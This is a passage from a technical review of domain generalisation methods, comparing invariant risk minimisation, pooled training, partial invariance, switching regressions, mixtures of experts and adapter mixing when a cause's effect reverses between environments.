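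For each task, the researchers used published research to sort the inputs. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider group, "arguably causal", added inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may also affect. In the diabetes task, they classified education and past smoking as causal, obesity as only arguably causal because insulin treatment can increase weight, and high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes. The causal group was often small, with 4 of the 23 inputs for income and 5 of the 7,491 for hospital mortality.

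They then trained about 42,000 models of many kinds across the groups of inputs. Within the margin of error, models with all the inputs had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments on all 16 tasks. Models with the arguably causal inputs came next, and those with only the strictly causal inputs came last. Models with all the inputs also often lost less accuracy when moved to a new environment. Models with the strictly causal inputs lost less accuracy on only one task, hospital mortality, where they just predicted the most common outcome. On seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome.

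In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt considered some inputs to be effects of the outcome. Adding these to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in new environments on all five. They could run IRM and four other causal methods on eight tasks, and none beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs on any of them. Invariant causal prediction returned causes on only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some inputs, or a better selection may exist. To check, they tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none beat the full set, and the exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. This input is one of the clearest causes in the study, yet removing it improved accuracy in the new environment. A cause whose effect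 differs between environments would produce this pattern, but so might skills that are rare in the training data, and they don't explain the result.

Using all the data might work if environments differ only in how common each kind of person is, because the best prediction for a given person is then the same in all of them. A model that comes close to the best predictions in one environment will also do so in the others, and more inputs make its predictions more precise.

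*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes what the study tested. Several causal inputs had relationships with the outcome that changed between environments, while many non-causal inputs had stable ones. On this reading, the results show that the assumptions behind causal generalisation do not hold in these tables, but not whether causes transfer better where the assumptions do hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their findings do not contradict the theory, and note that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. The dispute matters little to a developer with a table of this kind, since restricting the model to known causes lost accuracy either way. It matters more for the running example, because the instability suggests that real causes change their effects. But a change in strength would be enough to produce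 that instability, so the study does not show that any effect reversed.

### When more data favours one method

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that the number of training cases each method needs depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, the rule that connects inputs to label is the same everywhere and both methods converge on it. Suppose that a developer chooses among N candidate models, and wants one whose risk is within ν of the best with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If no single loss exceeds L, enough cases for pooled training are

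(8L²/ν²) · log(2N/δ).

For IRM the formula has 4N in place of 2N, provided N is large. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM therefore needs about 4% more cases by this measure. That difference is too small to notice in practice, so IRM and pooling should roughly tie on a benchmark made of covariate shifts, as they did on DomainBed. Ahuja and colleagues suggest this explanation, since people labelled most of DomainBed's pictures by looking at them and would apply the same rule in every environment.

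The comparison changes when some inputs are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. Pooled training then converges on a rule that uses those inputs, and more data only brings it closer to that rule. IRM gets close to the rule that leaves them out if there are enough varied environments. If the relationship is a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments IRM needs grows like the number of inputs to the power p. The number of cases it needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the amount by which the developer lets the constraint be violated. IRM's distance from the right rule shrinks with √ε.

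They tested this with four versions of Coloured MNIST and between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In one version, they linked colour to label only by selecting which images to include, which leaves the labelling rule unchanged. IRM did no better than pooled training there. In the other three, colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. IRM had the lower error in all three at every sample size they highlight. The version with only a hidden cause was the hardest. IRM had an error of 45% and pooled training had 70%, while guessing would give 50%.

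A reversing cause does not fit this division well. In their linear model, one group of variables has a fixed effect on the label, and the rest can correlate in any way with what the first group leaves unexplained. Shortcuts belong to the second group, but so does x2, which accounts for half of what x1 leaves unexplained. The analysis therefore treats the pooled weight of 0.8 on x2 as an error to remove, like a weight on the background of a photograph.

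### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Pooling all the data does well even though it is the method that most readily uses shortcuts, which supporters of invariance consider harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because most benchmarks contain no shift that would make the shortcuts harmful.

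A benchmark reveals reliance on a shortcut only if a model that uses the shortcut does worse in the test environment than one that ignores it. A change in the shortcut's strength is not enough. In Example 1 from the IRM paper, the link between x3 and the label is weaker in a new test environment with σ² = 5 than in training, but the pooled rule has a risk of 0.90 there and the stable rule has a risk of 5. A researcher who tested only in that environment would conclude that invariance was a mistake, while one who tested only at σ² = 0.1 would conclude the opposite.

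Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a shortcut in this way, and prove that a common pattern, called accuracy on the line, disappears when the conditions hold. The pattern appears when researchers plot many models' accuracy in the training environments against their accuracy in the test environment, and the points lie close to a rising line. The models that fit the training data best then also do best in the new environment, so any shortcuts they learned did not harm their performance there.

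Researchers can therefore test a benchmark by training many models and looking at the plot. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the researchers applied this test to datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Many of the image datasets showed the rising line, and only a few datasets passed. The researchers call datasets that show the line misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. They also found that shortcuts are a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million reader comments from news sites. They recommend looking for natural interventions that change conditions abruptly, such as a pandemic, when building future benchmarks.

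Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, gives a medical example. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model would still do well at a new hospital whose X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, so a benchmark built from the two hospitals would show no problem. But the model would fail on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

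Someone who favours pooling can accept all this and still argue that if shortcuts usually stay useful across hospitals, cameras and countries, a developer should usually keep them. Many of the datasets with a rising line come from real sources, which supports this view. The two sides then disagree about what a benchmark is for. An average over typical shifts is the right guide for someone who will face typical shifts and can tolerate an occasional failure, but it gives little assurance to a hospital that needs to know about the untreated patients.

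A second study weakens the claim that harmful shortcuts are rare even in typical data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of cases where the line slopes downwards, so that models with higher accuracy in training have lower accuracy on the group. They found such groups in benchmarks whose overall line rises, and some contained more than half of the test set. Any such search will find some cases where good models happen to fail, so the more persuasive evidence is that the groups are large and their members share recognisable features. Noisy data and irrelevant inputs together can also produce a downward slope, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line*.

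### What an average hides about a reversing cause

None of these image benchmarks was designed to include a cause that reverses its effect, and the designers generally try to keep such changes out. *NICO++* (2023) measured two kinds of shift in nine image datasets, one in the inputs and one in the rule that connects them to the label. It presents its own dataset as the best for evaluation because that dataset has the most input shift and the least rule shift. This is sensible for testing whether models recognise a dog in any surroundings, but it means that a high score for pooled training on such a dataset is no evidence about x2. Coloured MNIST does contain a reversal, but the feature that reverses is a shortcut rather than a cause. The tables that Nastl and Hardt used are more likely to contain reversing causes, but Nastl and Hardt report accuracy for whole environments, where a reversal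 in a small group could go unnoticed.

Even a benchmark with a reversing cause could make pooled training look good. An example is the earlier case of ten environments with one reversed, if we compare models that all give x1 its correct weight but give x2 different weights.

| Weight on x2 | Risk in the nine | Risk in the reversed one | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 2.96 | 1.52 |
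| 0.8 (pooled training) | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 |

Each step towards the pooled weight improves the average score but worsens the score in the reversed environment. Salaudeen and colleagues found the same pattern inside real test sets, with a rising line overall and a falling one in part of the data. In the reversed environment, among cases with the same x1, those with higher predictions tend to have lower outcomes. If the prediction decided who received a treatment, the model would rank these people backwards, and its average score would not reveal the problem.

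DomainBed's procedure of hiding each environment in turn would favour pooled training here too. When the hidden environment is one of the nine where c is +1, pooled training gives x2 a weight of 7/9 and has a risk of 1.05, while IRM drops x2 and has a risk of 2. When the reversed environment is hidden, c is +1 in every training environment, so both methods give x2 a weight of 1 and have a risk of 5. The average risk is 1.44 for pooled training and 2.3 for IRM. Dropping x2 raises IRM's risk in the nine cases where no protection is needed, and IRM gives no protection when the reversed environment is hidden, because a method cannot react to a reversal that is absent from its training data.

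Reporting accuracy in the worst environment alongside the average would at least reveal the failure, and it can change which method looks best. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a method that was competitive with its rivals on average accuracy but beat them all in the worst environment.

A few labelled cases from the new environment can also reveal a reversal. Kostin and colleagues study a developer who has several candidate models fitted to plenty of old data and a small labelled sample from the new environment. They prove that the number of labels needed to pick the best candidate grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in risk between the candidates in the new environment, and that no procedure can reliably pick it with far fewer. Suppose the candidates are the model with weights (1, 1) and the one that uses x1 alone. If the new environment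 has c = −1, their risks are 5 and 2, a gap of 3. If the effect of x2 has only weakened to 0.4, the risks are 1.36 and 1.16, and the developer needs roughly fifteen times as many labels to tell which is better. The change that most damages a pooled model, a full reversal, is therefore also the easiest to detect once labels are available.

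## The case for invariance within groups of environments

IRM drops a cause whose effect reverses, and pooled training gives it an average effect. A developer who knows in which environments the effect has the same sign can avoid both compromises. Choraria and colleagues propose partial invariance, which requires a stable rule only within a group of environments where the label is produced in the same way.

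### What grouping fixes and what invariance fixes

Suppose the running example has four training environments, two with c = +1 and two with c = −1. The inputs x1 and x2 and the noise in y each have variance σ², which is 1 in one environment of each pair and 4 in the other. The noise in x3 always has variance 1. The developer fits one model to each pair.

For a prediction a·x1 + b·x2 + d·x3, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

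σ²·[(a + d)(a + d − 1) + (b + cd)(b + cd − c) + d(d − 1)] + d² = 0.

Within a pair, only σ² changes, so the bracket has the same value in both environments. The equation can hold in both only if the bracket and d are zero, which removes x3. Of the remaining weights, (1, c, 0) has the lowest risk because it is the rule that produces y.

| Method | Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Risk where σ² = 1 | Risk in a new environment with σ² = 0.1 |
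|---|---|---|---|
| IRM on all four environments | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| IRM within each pair | 1, c, 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pooled training on all four | 0.17, 0, 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Pooled training within each pair | 0.29, 0.29c, 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Grouping brings back x2 in both pooled training and IRM. Invariance removes x3, which raises the risk where x3 works as it did in training but protects the model when σ² falls to 0.1. At that value, both pooled models do worse than always predicting 0, which has a risk of 0.3.

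If x1 and x2 were the only inputs, pooled training within a pair would also find (1, c), so invariance would add nothing. When every input is a cause, Choraria and colleagues expect ordinary pooled training to beat both partial invariance and IRM. To see why, suppose every variance in the example is 1 and y has four more causes, each with an effect of 0.5 in half the environments and 1.5 in the rest. With enough environments in the group, partial invariance drops all four and has a risk of 6. Pooled training on all the environments gives x2 a weight of 0 if its effect is reversed in half of them, but it gives each of the four extra causes a weight of 1, so its risk is 3.

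The environments in a group must have the same c but differ in other ways, because IRM keeps x3 if its best weight is the same throughout the group. Smaller groups therefore preserve more of the real causes but make it harder for IRM to detect a shortcut.

Choraria and colleagues offer two versions of the method. Partitioning trains only on the chosen group. To use all the data, conditioning minimises the risk over all the training environments but applies the invariance constraint only to the group. Conditioning is risky when a cause reverses its effect. If the group is the pair with c = +1, the constraint allows both (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Over all four environments, (1, 0, 0) has the lower average risk, so conditioning drops x2, as IRM does.

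### Finding the right group

The theory assumes an oracle, a source of information about how different two environments are. Given a reference environment, the oracle accepts any other environment in which at most δ causes have a different effect on the label. It counts how many effects differ, not by how much, so a full reversal counts the same as a slight weakening.

Theorem 1 concerns one cause of interest, whose effect changes less readily than those of the other changing causes. An environment that resembles the reference overall then probably agrees with it about this cause too. Let C be the number of causes, and suppose each of the other changing causes has more than α times as many possible weights as the cause of interest. If the group contains n environments, IRM recovers the right weight with a probability of at least

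(p/(p + 1))ⁿ, where p is at least (C − 1 − δ)·α/δ.

With 22 causes, δ = 2 and α = 2, p is at least 19. The bound then falls from 77% for a group of five environments to 36% for a group of twenty, because each extra environment is another chance for the oracle to admit one with the wrong effect. The proof also requires the group to include an environment where none of the other changing causes has an effect. The oracle would approve such an environment only if at most δ of those causes have an effect in the reference environment.

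Environments that pass the oracle's check can be extremely rare. In the example with 22 causes, suppose the cause of interest has two equally likely weights and each of the other twenty changing causes has five. Only about one environment in sixty billion would be close enough to the reference. Choraria and colleagues accept that their worst-case theorem requires an infeasible number of environments, but they hope that two will often be enough in practice, as with IRM. Real environments also tend to be more alike than random draws. For example, house buyers in one decade want much the same things as buyers in the next.

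Without an oracle, a developer would have to search through possible groupings of the environments. Ten environments can be split into two groups in 511 ways and twenty in 524,287, and each split requires training new models. The developer could also end up choosing a group in which a shortcut happens to be stable.

To find the causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, Perry and colleagues compare environments two at a time, which takes only 45 comparisons for ten environments. For each candidate graph, they count the mechanisms that appear to change in each pair and add up the counts. They prove that no graph has a lower total than the true one. Suppose one environment in ten is reversed, the noise in y has the same variance everywhere, and the noise in x3 has a different variance in each environment. The rule that produces y from x1 and x2 then changes only in the nine pairs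 that include the reversed environment, whereas a rule that also uses x3 changes in all 45. A test that requires stability across all ten environments would reject both rules. The pairwise method relies on changes being sparse, meaning that most mechanisms stay the same between any two environments.

### Experiments with dates and tags

In their experiments, Choraria and colleagues replaced the oracle with information that comes with the data, such as dates. They predicted house prices from 32 numerical features, treating each decade of construction as an environment. The training houses were built from 1910 to 1970 and the test houses from 1970 to 2010. For partial invariance, they chose 1930 to 1970, the training decades closest to the test period. The table gives mean squared errors ± the spread over five runs.

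| Method | Years in the group | Average error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Pooled training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 ± 0.015 | 1.129 ± 0.038 |
| Partial invariance, partitioning | 1930–1970 | 0.427 ± 0.009 | 0.873 ± 0.024 |
| Partial invariance, conditioning | 1930–1970 | 0.490 ± 0.014 | 1.035 ± 0.034 |

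Partitioning did much better than IRM, but most of the gain came from leaving out the oldest houses, which also helped pooled training. On the same years, the average errors of partitioning and pooled training differ by less than the spread. Invariance made a clear difference only in the worst decade, where it reduced the error from 0.963 to 0.873.

MetaShift is a collection of photographs tagged by context, such as "dog on a shelf". Choraria and colleagues calculated the distance between two contexts from the number of photographs they share. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs. The test context was dogs with shelves, and the training dogs came from contexts at four distances from it. Partial invariance used the half of the training data nearer the test context, and one version also used 10% of the other half.

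| Accuracy at distance | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, all data | 77.7 ± 7.8% | 56.0 ± 17.9% | 49.3 ± 11.9% | 66.7 ± 11.4% |
| Pooled training, nearer half | 82.3 ± 4.5% | 79.0 ± 8.6% | 38.7 ± 7.4% | 66.3 ± 19.2% |
| Partial invariance, nearer half | 96.0 ± 5.0% | 81.7 ± 4.5% | 48.7 ± 8.3% | 65.0 ± 14.2% |
| Partial invariance, 10% added | 71.0 ± 10.7% | 81.3 ± 14.7% | 72.7 ± 8.7% | 69.0 ± 18.4% |

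Partial invariance has the best averages, but each comes from only three runs. Adding a few more photographs lowered its accuracy by 25 points at the shortest distance and raised it by 24 points at a distance of 0.81. Such large swings suggest the ranking could change with more runs. At 0.54, nearly all the improvement over pooled training on all the data came from the choice of group.

In another MetaShift test, only the proportions of the contexts changed between training and testing. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 12% of the training pictures but half of the test pictures. Accuracy on the test pictures was 81.6% with pooled training and 73.7% with the best version of partial invariance.

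The gains on text were smaller. SciERC is a set of computer science publications in which a model labels scientific terms by type, such as task, method or material. Choraria and colleagues trained on publications from 1980 to 2009 and tested on those from 2010 to 2016. Pooled training reached 80.0 ± 1.2%, IRM 79.5 ± 0.5% and the best version of partial invariance 81.2 ± 0.8%. The 1.7-point advantage over IRM is larger than either method's spread, but the 1.2-point advantage over pooled training only equals the spread of pooled training. The best version used conditioning, which may help a large language model because it keeps all the training data. The house-price model had only 32 weights to fit and did better without the old data.

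A second text task was to identify which of two conferences had published a paper. IRM on papers from 2006 to 2017 reached 84.6 ± 1.3%, and partitioning on papers from 2012 onwards reached 88.2 ± 1.6%. Pooled training on the same recent papers reached 87.5 ± 1.4%, so most of the gain again came from selecting recent data.

None of these experiments shows a coefficient changing sign, since old data would also hurt if the effect of a house's size on its price had only grown or shrunk. An earlier paper from the same group, *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to a reversal. It simulates 24 environments, each with a lower and an upper class that a model separates with a single threshold. In one setting, the classes are centred at 1 and 2 in the first environment, at 2 and 3 in the second, and so on. A measurement of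 2 therefore indicates the upper class in the first environment and the lower class in the second.

If we ignore the overlap between classes within an environment, any single threshold misclassifies about 48% of cases, because it separates the classes in at most one environment and assigns every case in each of the others to one class. Using one threshold for every two environments reduces the error to 25%. In the simulations with widely spaced environments and well-separated classes, using more groups could reduce both the average error and the inequality between environments. When neighbouring environments overlapped more, extra groups reduced the average error but increased that inequality.

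### A hidden switch within each environment

Partial invariance puts whole environments into groups. This does not work for a website that reviews both cars and films, because the effect of "unpredictable" changes from one review to the next. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference*, treat the subject of the review as a hidden switch H with a small number of positions. Each position has its own regression:

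y = μ_j + x·β_j + noise_j when H = j.

They call a set of inputs h-invariant, for "hidden invariance", if the same collection of regressions fits every environment. The intercepts μ_j, coefficients β_j and noise variances must stay the same, but the proportion of cases in each position may vary.

Suppose 90% of the reviews on one site and 30% on another are about films. An ordinary regression gives x2 a weight of 0.8 on the first site and −0.4 on the second, so the original method of Peters and colleagues would reject x1 and x2 as the set of causes. But both sites mix the same two regressions, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the set is h-invariant.

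The number of positions has to be small. Christiansen and Peters prove that without some limit on the hidden variable, every set of inputs would pass, because the switch could take a new position for each case and no two cases would have to follow the same rule. In most of their work, they allow two positions.

To test a set of inputs, Christiansen and Peters fit the two regressions separately in each environment and calculate a confidence region, the range of coefficients and variances compatible with the data. The set passes if the regions from all the environments share at least one point. The numbering of the two regressions is arbitrary, so the test considers both orders. The likelihood could also grow without limit if one regression passed exactly through a single data point and its noise variance shrank to zero, so they set a minimum variance or make the variances equal.

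The rest of the procedure follows the original method and, with enough data, has the same 95% guarantee against reporting false causes. In simulations with two causes and one effect of the label, false reports stayed below 5% even when the test wrongly rejected the true set about half the time. These errors usually make the procedure miss causes rather than report false ones. With more data, it tended to find both causes.

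The switch in these simulations made each effect stronger without changing its sign. A reversal should be easier to detect, because slopes of +1 and −1 differ more than slopes of 1 and 1.5. Christiansen and Peters also tried a hidden variable that varied continuously around zero and multiplied the effects of both causes, so their signs reversed. The procedure then usually reported no causes, because two regressions cannot represent a continuous range of effects.

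The definition requires every position of the switch to occur in every environment. The running example violates this because c is fixed within each environment, which leaves only one regression to fit. An analyst would have to redraw the environments so that each contained cases with both signs.

Christiansen and Peters drew their boundaries this way when they analysed satellite data from North America. Their label was the faint light that plants emit during photosynthesis, and their inputs were sunlight, the light absorbed by chlorophyll, and a measure of photosynthesis. Background knowledge suggested that only absorbed light was a direct cause, and that its effect differed between cropland and evergreen forest. They removed the vegetation type from the data and used two halves of the year as environments, so that both types appeared in each.

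With up to 390 observations, the procedure mostly selected absorbed light alone. At three larger sample sizes, it added sunlight, perhaps because the measurements of absorbed light were imperfect. With the largest samples, it rejected every set and returned nothing, because the test could then detect even small differences between the two halves of the year.

Given the right cause, the fitted regressions also recovered the vegetation type of more than 95% of the map squares. But this required the emitted light, which is the label, so a developer could not use the same calculation to determine which regression applies to a new case before its label is known.

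### Letting a router choose what to align

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, train a network to form the groups itself. Their method, MESSI, uses a mixture of experts, which combines several sub-models (the experts) with a router that sets how much each one contributes to the answer for a given input. The router also influences which environments each expert must treat alike.

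They motivate it with a theorem about what happens as the number of environments grows. Let Z be the features a network extracts, Y the label and D the environment. The network maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ · Σ I(Z; D | Y), summed over all pairs of environments.

The first term is the information the features carry about the label. Each term in the sum measures how well the features distinguish the two environments of a pair once the label is known. Nguyen and colleagues prove that adding environments cannot raise the best achievable value. Nor can it raise the information the best features carry about the label, if those features are always perfectly invariant.

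The proof uses only the fact that new environments add non-negative penalties, so it would work for any non-negative penalty. It does not show how much information is lost, if any. Losing information also may not reduce accuracy in a new environment, since the lost information could be a shortcut.

Their experiments provide better evidence that strong alignment can do harm. On one split of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy in the new style was 89.2% with no alignment penalty and 91.7% with a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 10, the features barely differed between environments, but accuracy fell to 16.1%.

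MESSI's invariance differs from IRM's, although Nguyen and colleagues place the two in the same family. IRM requires the average label given the features to be the same in every environment, whereas MESSI aligns the distribution of the features given the label. Suppose that a test is correct for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy patients at each of two hospitals. MESSI's condition holds even if half the patients at one hospital are sick and only 10% at the other. IRM's condition then fails, because a positive result means an 80% chance of illness at the first hospital and 31% at the second.

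In the running example, the two conditions favour different inputs. Given y, x3 is y plus noise of variance 1 in every environment, so it satisfies MESSI's condition. The stable cause x1 violates it, because its variance given y is 2σ²/3, which changes with σ². A method that aligns features given the label would therefore tend to keep x3, an effect of the label, and suppress x1, its cause.

MESSI's training loss has five terms. The first is the ordinary classification error. The second measures how far each expert's features for a given class in one environment would have to move to match those in another, so minimizing it aligns them. The other three encourage confident routing, a spread of work across the six experts, and differences between the experts' outputs.

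MESSI weakens global alignment but doesn't remove it, because every pair of environments keeps a weight of at least 0.25. If an expert handles shares r and s of the cases from a class in two environments, the pair has a weight of σ(4r)·σ(4s), where σ is the logistic function. The weight is 0.96 when the expert handles every case in both environments, 0.49 when it handles all the cases in one and none in the other, and 0.25 when it handles none in either.

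On four DomainBed datasets, MESSI averaged 66.2%, compared with 61.9% for pooled training of the same type of network and 64.2% for GMoE, the best rival mixture of experts. A version using a distance measure that takes less computation reached only 64.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also tested on wildlife photographs from camera locations outside the training set, using a score that weights every species equally. MESSI scored 33.2 out of 100, and the better of two rival mixtures of experts scored 28.0.

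Their tests on PACS separate the effect of the experts from that of the alignment.

| Version | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Experts with no alignment | 89.1 ± 0.3% |
| Alignment of all pairs | 87.1 ± 0.2% |
| Alignment of random pairs | 87.0 ± 0.1% |
| Alignment chosen by the router, without the confidence and balance terms | 89.0 ± 0.2% |
| Full MESSI | 90.9 ± 0.7% |

Aligning all pairs lowered the score by two points, and letting the router choose the pairs avoided that loss. The method outperformed plain experts with all four terms, but did slightly or clearly worse than them when any one term was removed. It scored 86.9% without the alignment term and between 87.1% and 88.8% without one of the other three.

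Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of adding environments on rotated and coloured digits, keeping the total number of training images fixed. MESSI's accuracy peaked at 75.3% with nine environments and fell to 73.5% with seventeen. CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across all environments, fell from 72.0% to 69.4% with its weakest penalty and from 67.7% to 59.8% with its strongest, so stronger global alignment evidently made the decline worse. The comparison included no model without alignment, so we can't tell how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Colour is a shortcut whose meaning reverses between these environments, while the digit's shape keeps its meaning.

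The main difficulty in using MESSI for a reversing cause is that its router receives only the image, not the name of the environment. The router can distinguish a sketch from a photograph, but a dog has the same label in both. In the running example, x1 and x2 have the same distribution whether c is +1 or −1, so a router that reads only those inputs cannot send the c = +1 and c = −1 cases to different experts.

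The same problem affects an example Nguyen and colleagues use to support their approach. The label is −1 or +1 with equal probability. In two environments, the first feature equals the label and the second is noise, while in two others the roles are swapped. They argue that a single invariant representation must give up at least one of the useful features, whereas separate representations for the two groups can keep both. But if the noise is also −1 or +1 with equal probability, all four combinations of the features are equally common in every environment, so the router cannot distinguish the groups. If the groups are equally common, a model can then be right at most 75% of the time, by predicting the features' shared value when they agree and guessing when they differ. A model that uses only the sum of the two features can match this accuracy, and the sum's distribution given the label is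 identical in all four environments.

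## The case for letting the model depend on the environment

A router cannot infer the sign of c from x1 and x2 alone, but developers often know which hospital or website a case comes from. They can then give the model a different rule for each environment. In the running example, a model with the right sign for x2 in each environment would have a risk of 1 everywhere.

A separate model for each environment would achieve this. But it would also estimate the weight on x1 afresh each time, although x1 has the same effect everywhere. Many methods therefore share what is common and fit only the rest per environment:

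weights in environment e = θ + δ_e.

Here θ is shared by all environments and δ_e is the correction for environment e. In the example, θ can be (1, 0) and δ_e can be (0, +1) or (0, −1). Other splits give the same predictions, such as shared weights of (1, 0.8) with corrections of +0.2 and −1.8 on x2. A penalty on large corrections selects one split, and it also keeps the weights for an environment with few cases close to the shared weights.

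### Experts that compete for the data

One version of the idea trains an expert for each environment and combines their predictions with a router. If the training data record the environment, each expert can learn from its own cases. If not, the experts can sort the data themselves, as Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*. (Parascandolo later led the work on the AND-mask.)

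"Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms" describes an experiment on MNIST digits altered in ten ways: shifted by four pixels in one of eight directions, swapped between light and dark, or given added noise. The training data did not record which alteration each digit had. Ten small networks, called experts, each produced a restored version of every image. Another network, trained to tell original digits from restored ones, scored the results. Training then updated only the expert with the highest score for that image. An expert that was slightly better at removing noise would therefore train on more of the noisy images and improve further.

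In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert handled two alterations and another handled none. An ordinary digit classifier was right on 40% of the altered images, but after the experts restored the images, it came close to the 99% it reached on the originals. The experts also worked on letters from other alphabets, which were not in their training data. A single network trained in their place learned to undo at most one alteration, even with about twice as many weights as the ten experts combined.

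These alterations are visible in the image, so the scoring network can judge a restoration without a label. In the running example, x1 and x2 have the same distribution for both signs, so the experts would have to compete on how well they predict y. Suppose one expert has weights (1, 1), the other has (1, −1), and each case goes to the expert with the smaller error. Because of the noise in y, a quarter of the cases go to the wrong expert. If both signs are equally common, retraining each expert on the cases it wins moves the weights on x2 from ±1 to about ±1.14. Having the experts compete for whole environments avoids this bias, because the right expert is easy to identify when errors are averaged over many cases. Its mean squared error is 1, while the wrong expert's is 5.

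### Low-rank adapters

In a large network, a full set of corrections for each environment would be as big as the network itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the corrections much smaller. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank of the adapter. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

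If the network represents a cause as a single direction u in a layer's input, a rank of 8 is more than enough to reverse that cause's effect. Subtracting 2(Wu)uᵀ from W reverses the layer's response to u and leaves its response to all perpendicular directions unchanged. This correction has rank one, however large the layer is. In the running example, the corresponding correction adds +1 or −1 to a shared weight of 0 on x2.

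An adapter fits the environment that supplied its training data, so a new environment needs some mixture of existing adapters. Qorbani, Villani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Semantic Library Adaptation*, where the task was to label every pixel of a photograph, for example as road or sky. They trained one adapter for each of 20 domains, including indoor scenes and driving in fog, snow and darkness. They then used CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions from the web, to convert each adapter's training images into vectors, and stored the average for each adapter.

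For a new photograph, their method finds the adapters whose average vectors are nearest and adds them together:

W′ = W + Σ_i w_i·B_i·A_i.

The mixing weights w_i sum to one and are larger for nearer adapters. Mixing the adapters needs no further training. When testing on a domain, the researchers removed that domain's own adapter from the library. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are averages over 19 of the 20 domains, leaving out one that overlapped with the base model's training data.

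| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model without adapters | 39.39 |
| Equal mixture of all other adapters | 51.89 |
| Weighted mixture of the five nearest | 54.16 |
| Adapter trained on the test domain | 61.05 |

Most of the gain came from using any adapters at all. Choosing the nearest ones added about two points on average, but more in unusual conditions. For foggy nights, the method mixed adapters trained on fog with adapters trained on darkness and scored 52.4, compared with 45.2 for the equal mixture. The ranking was the same with a different base model.

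Other methods differ mainly in how they choose the mixture. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) uses known domain labels to send each training example to a single expert, and then learns a router that combines the experts according to the input. *HiLoRA* (2025) summarises each adapter's training data as a normal distribution and activates the adapters whose data most resemble the new input, so it doesn't need to train a router. *HiLoRA* comes with a proof that, with high probability, it selects the right adapter for a familiar task and the closest ones for an unfamiliar task.

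Mixing adapters according to how close their inputs are works well when similar inputs call for similar rules. A road is still a road in fog, so adapters for different weather make mostly compatible changes to the model. When a cause reverses its effect, the adapters make opposite changes. If half of them give x2 a weight of +1 and half give it −1, an equal mixture gives it a weight of 0, the same as IRM. If nine in ten give it +1 and the rest −1, the mixture gives 0.8, the same as pooled training. Measuring the distance between inputs would not improve the mixture, because the sign can't be predicted from x1 and x2.

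### Weighting environments by probability

Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the mixing weights a probabilistic meaning in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*. Their method, EmBER, assumes that every case has a hidden state z, such as a patient's true condition. Environments differ in how common each state is, but a given state produces the inputs and the label in the same way everywhere. The prediction for a new case is

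p(y | x) = Σ_e p(e | x) · p(y | x, e),

where the sum runs over the training environments. The first factor is the probability that a case with inputs x came from environment e. The second is the prediction that would be right in that environment.

For example, suppose that 10% of patients at clinic A and 90% at clinic B have a disease. A symptom occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. For a patient with the symptom, the probability of disease is 50% at clinic A and about 99% at clinic B. If we don't know the clinic, we should give clinic B more weight, because the symptom is much more common there. Weighting the clinics at 18% and 82% gives the correct answer, 90%, while weighting them equally gives 74%. Slavutsky and colleagues prove that, in a similar example, equal weights lead to the wrong answer however many environments the training data include.

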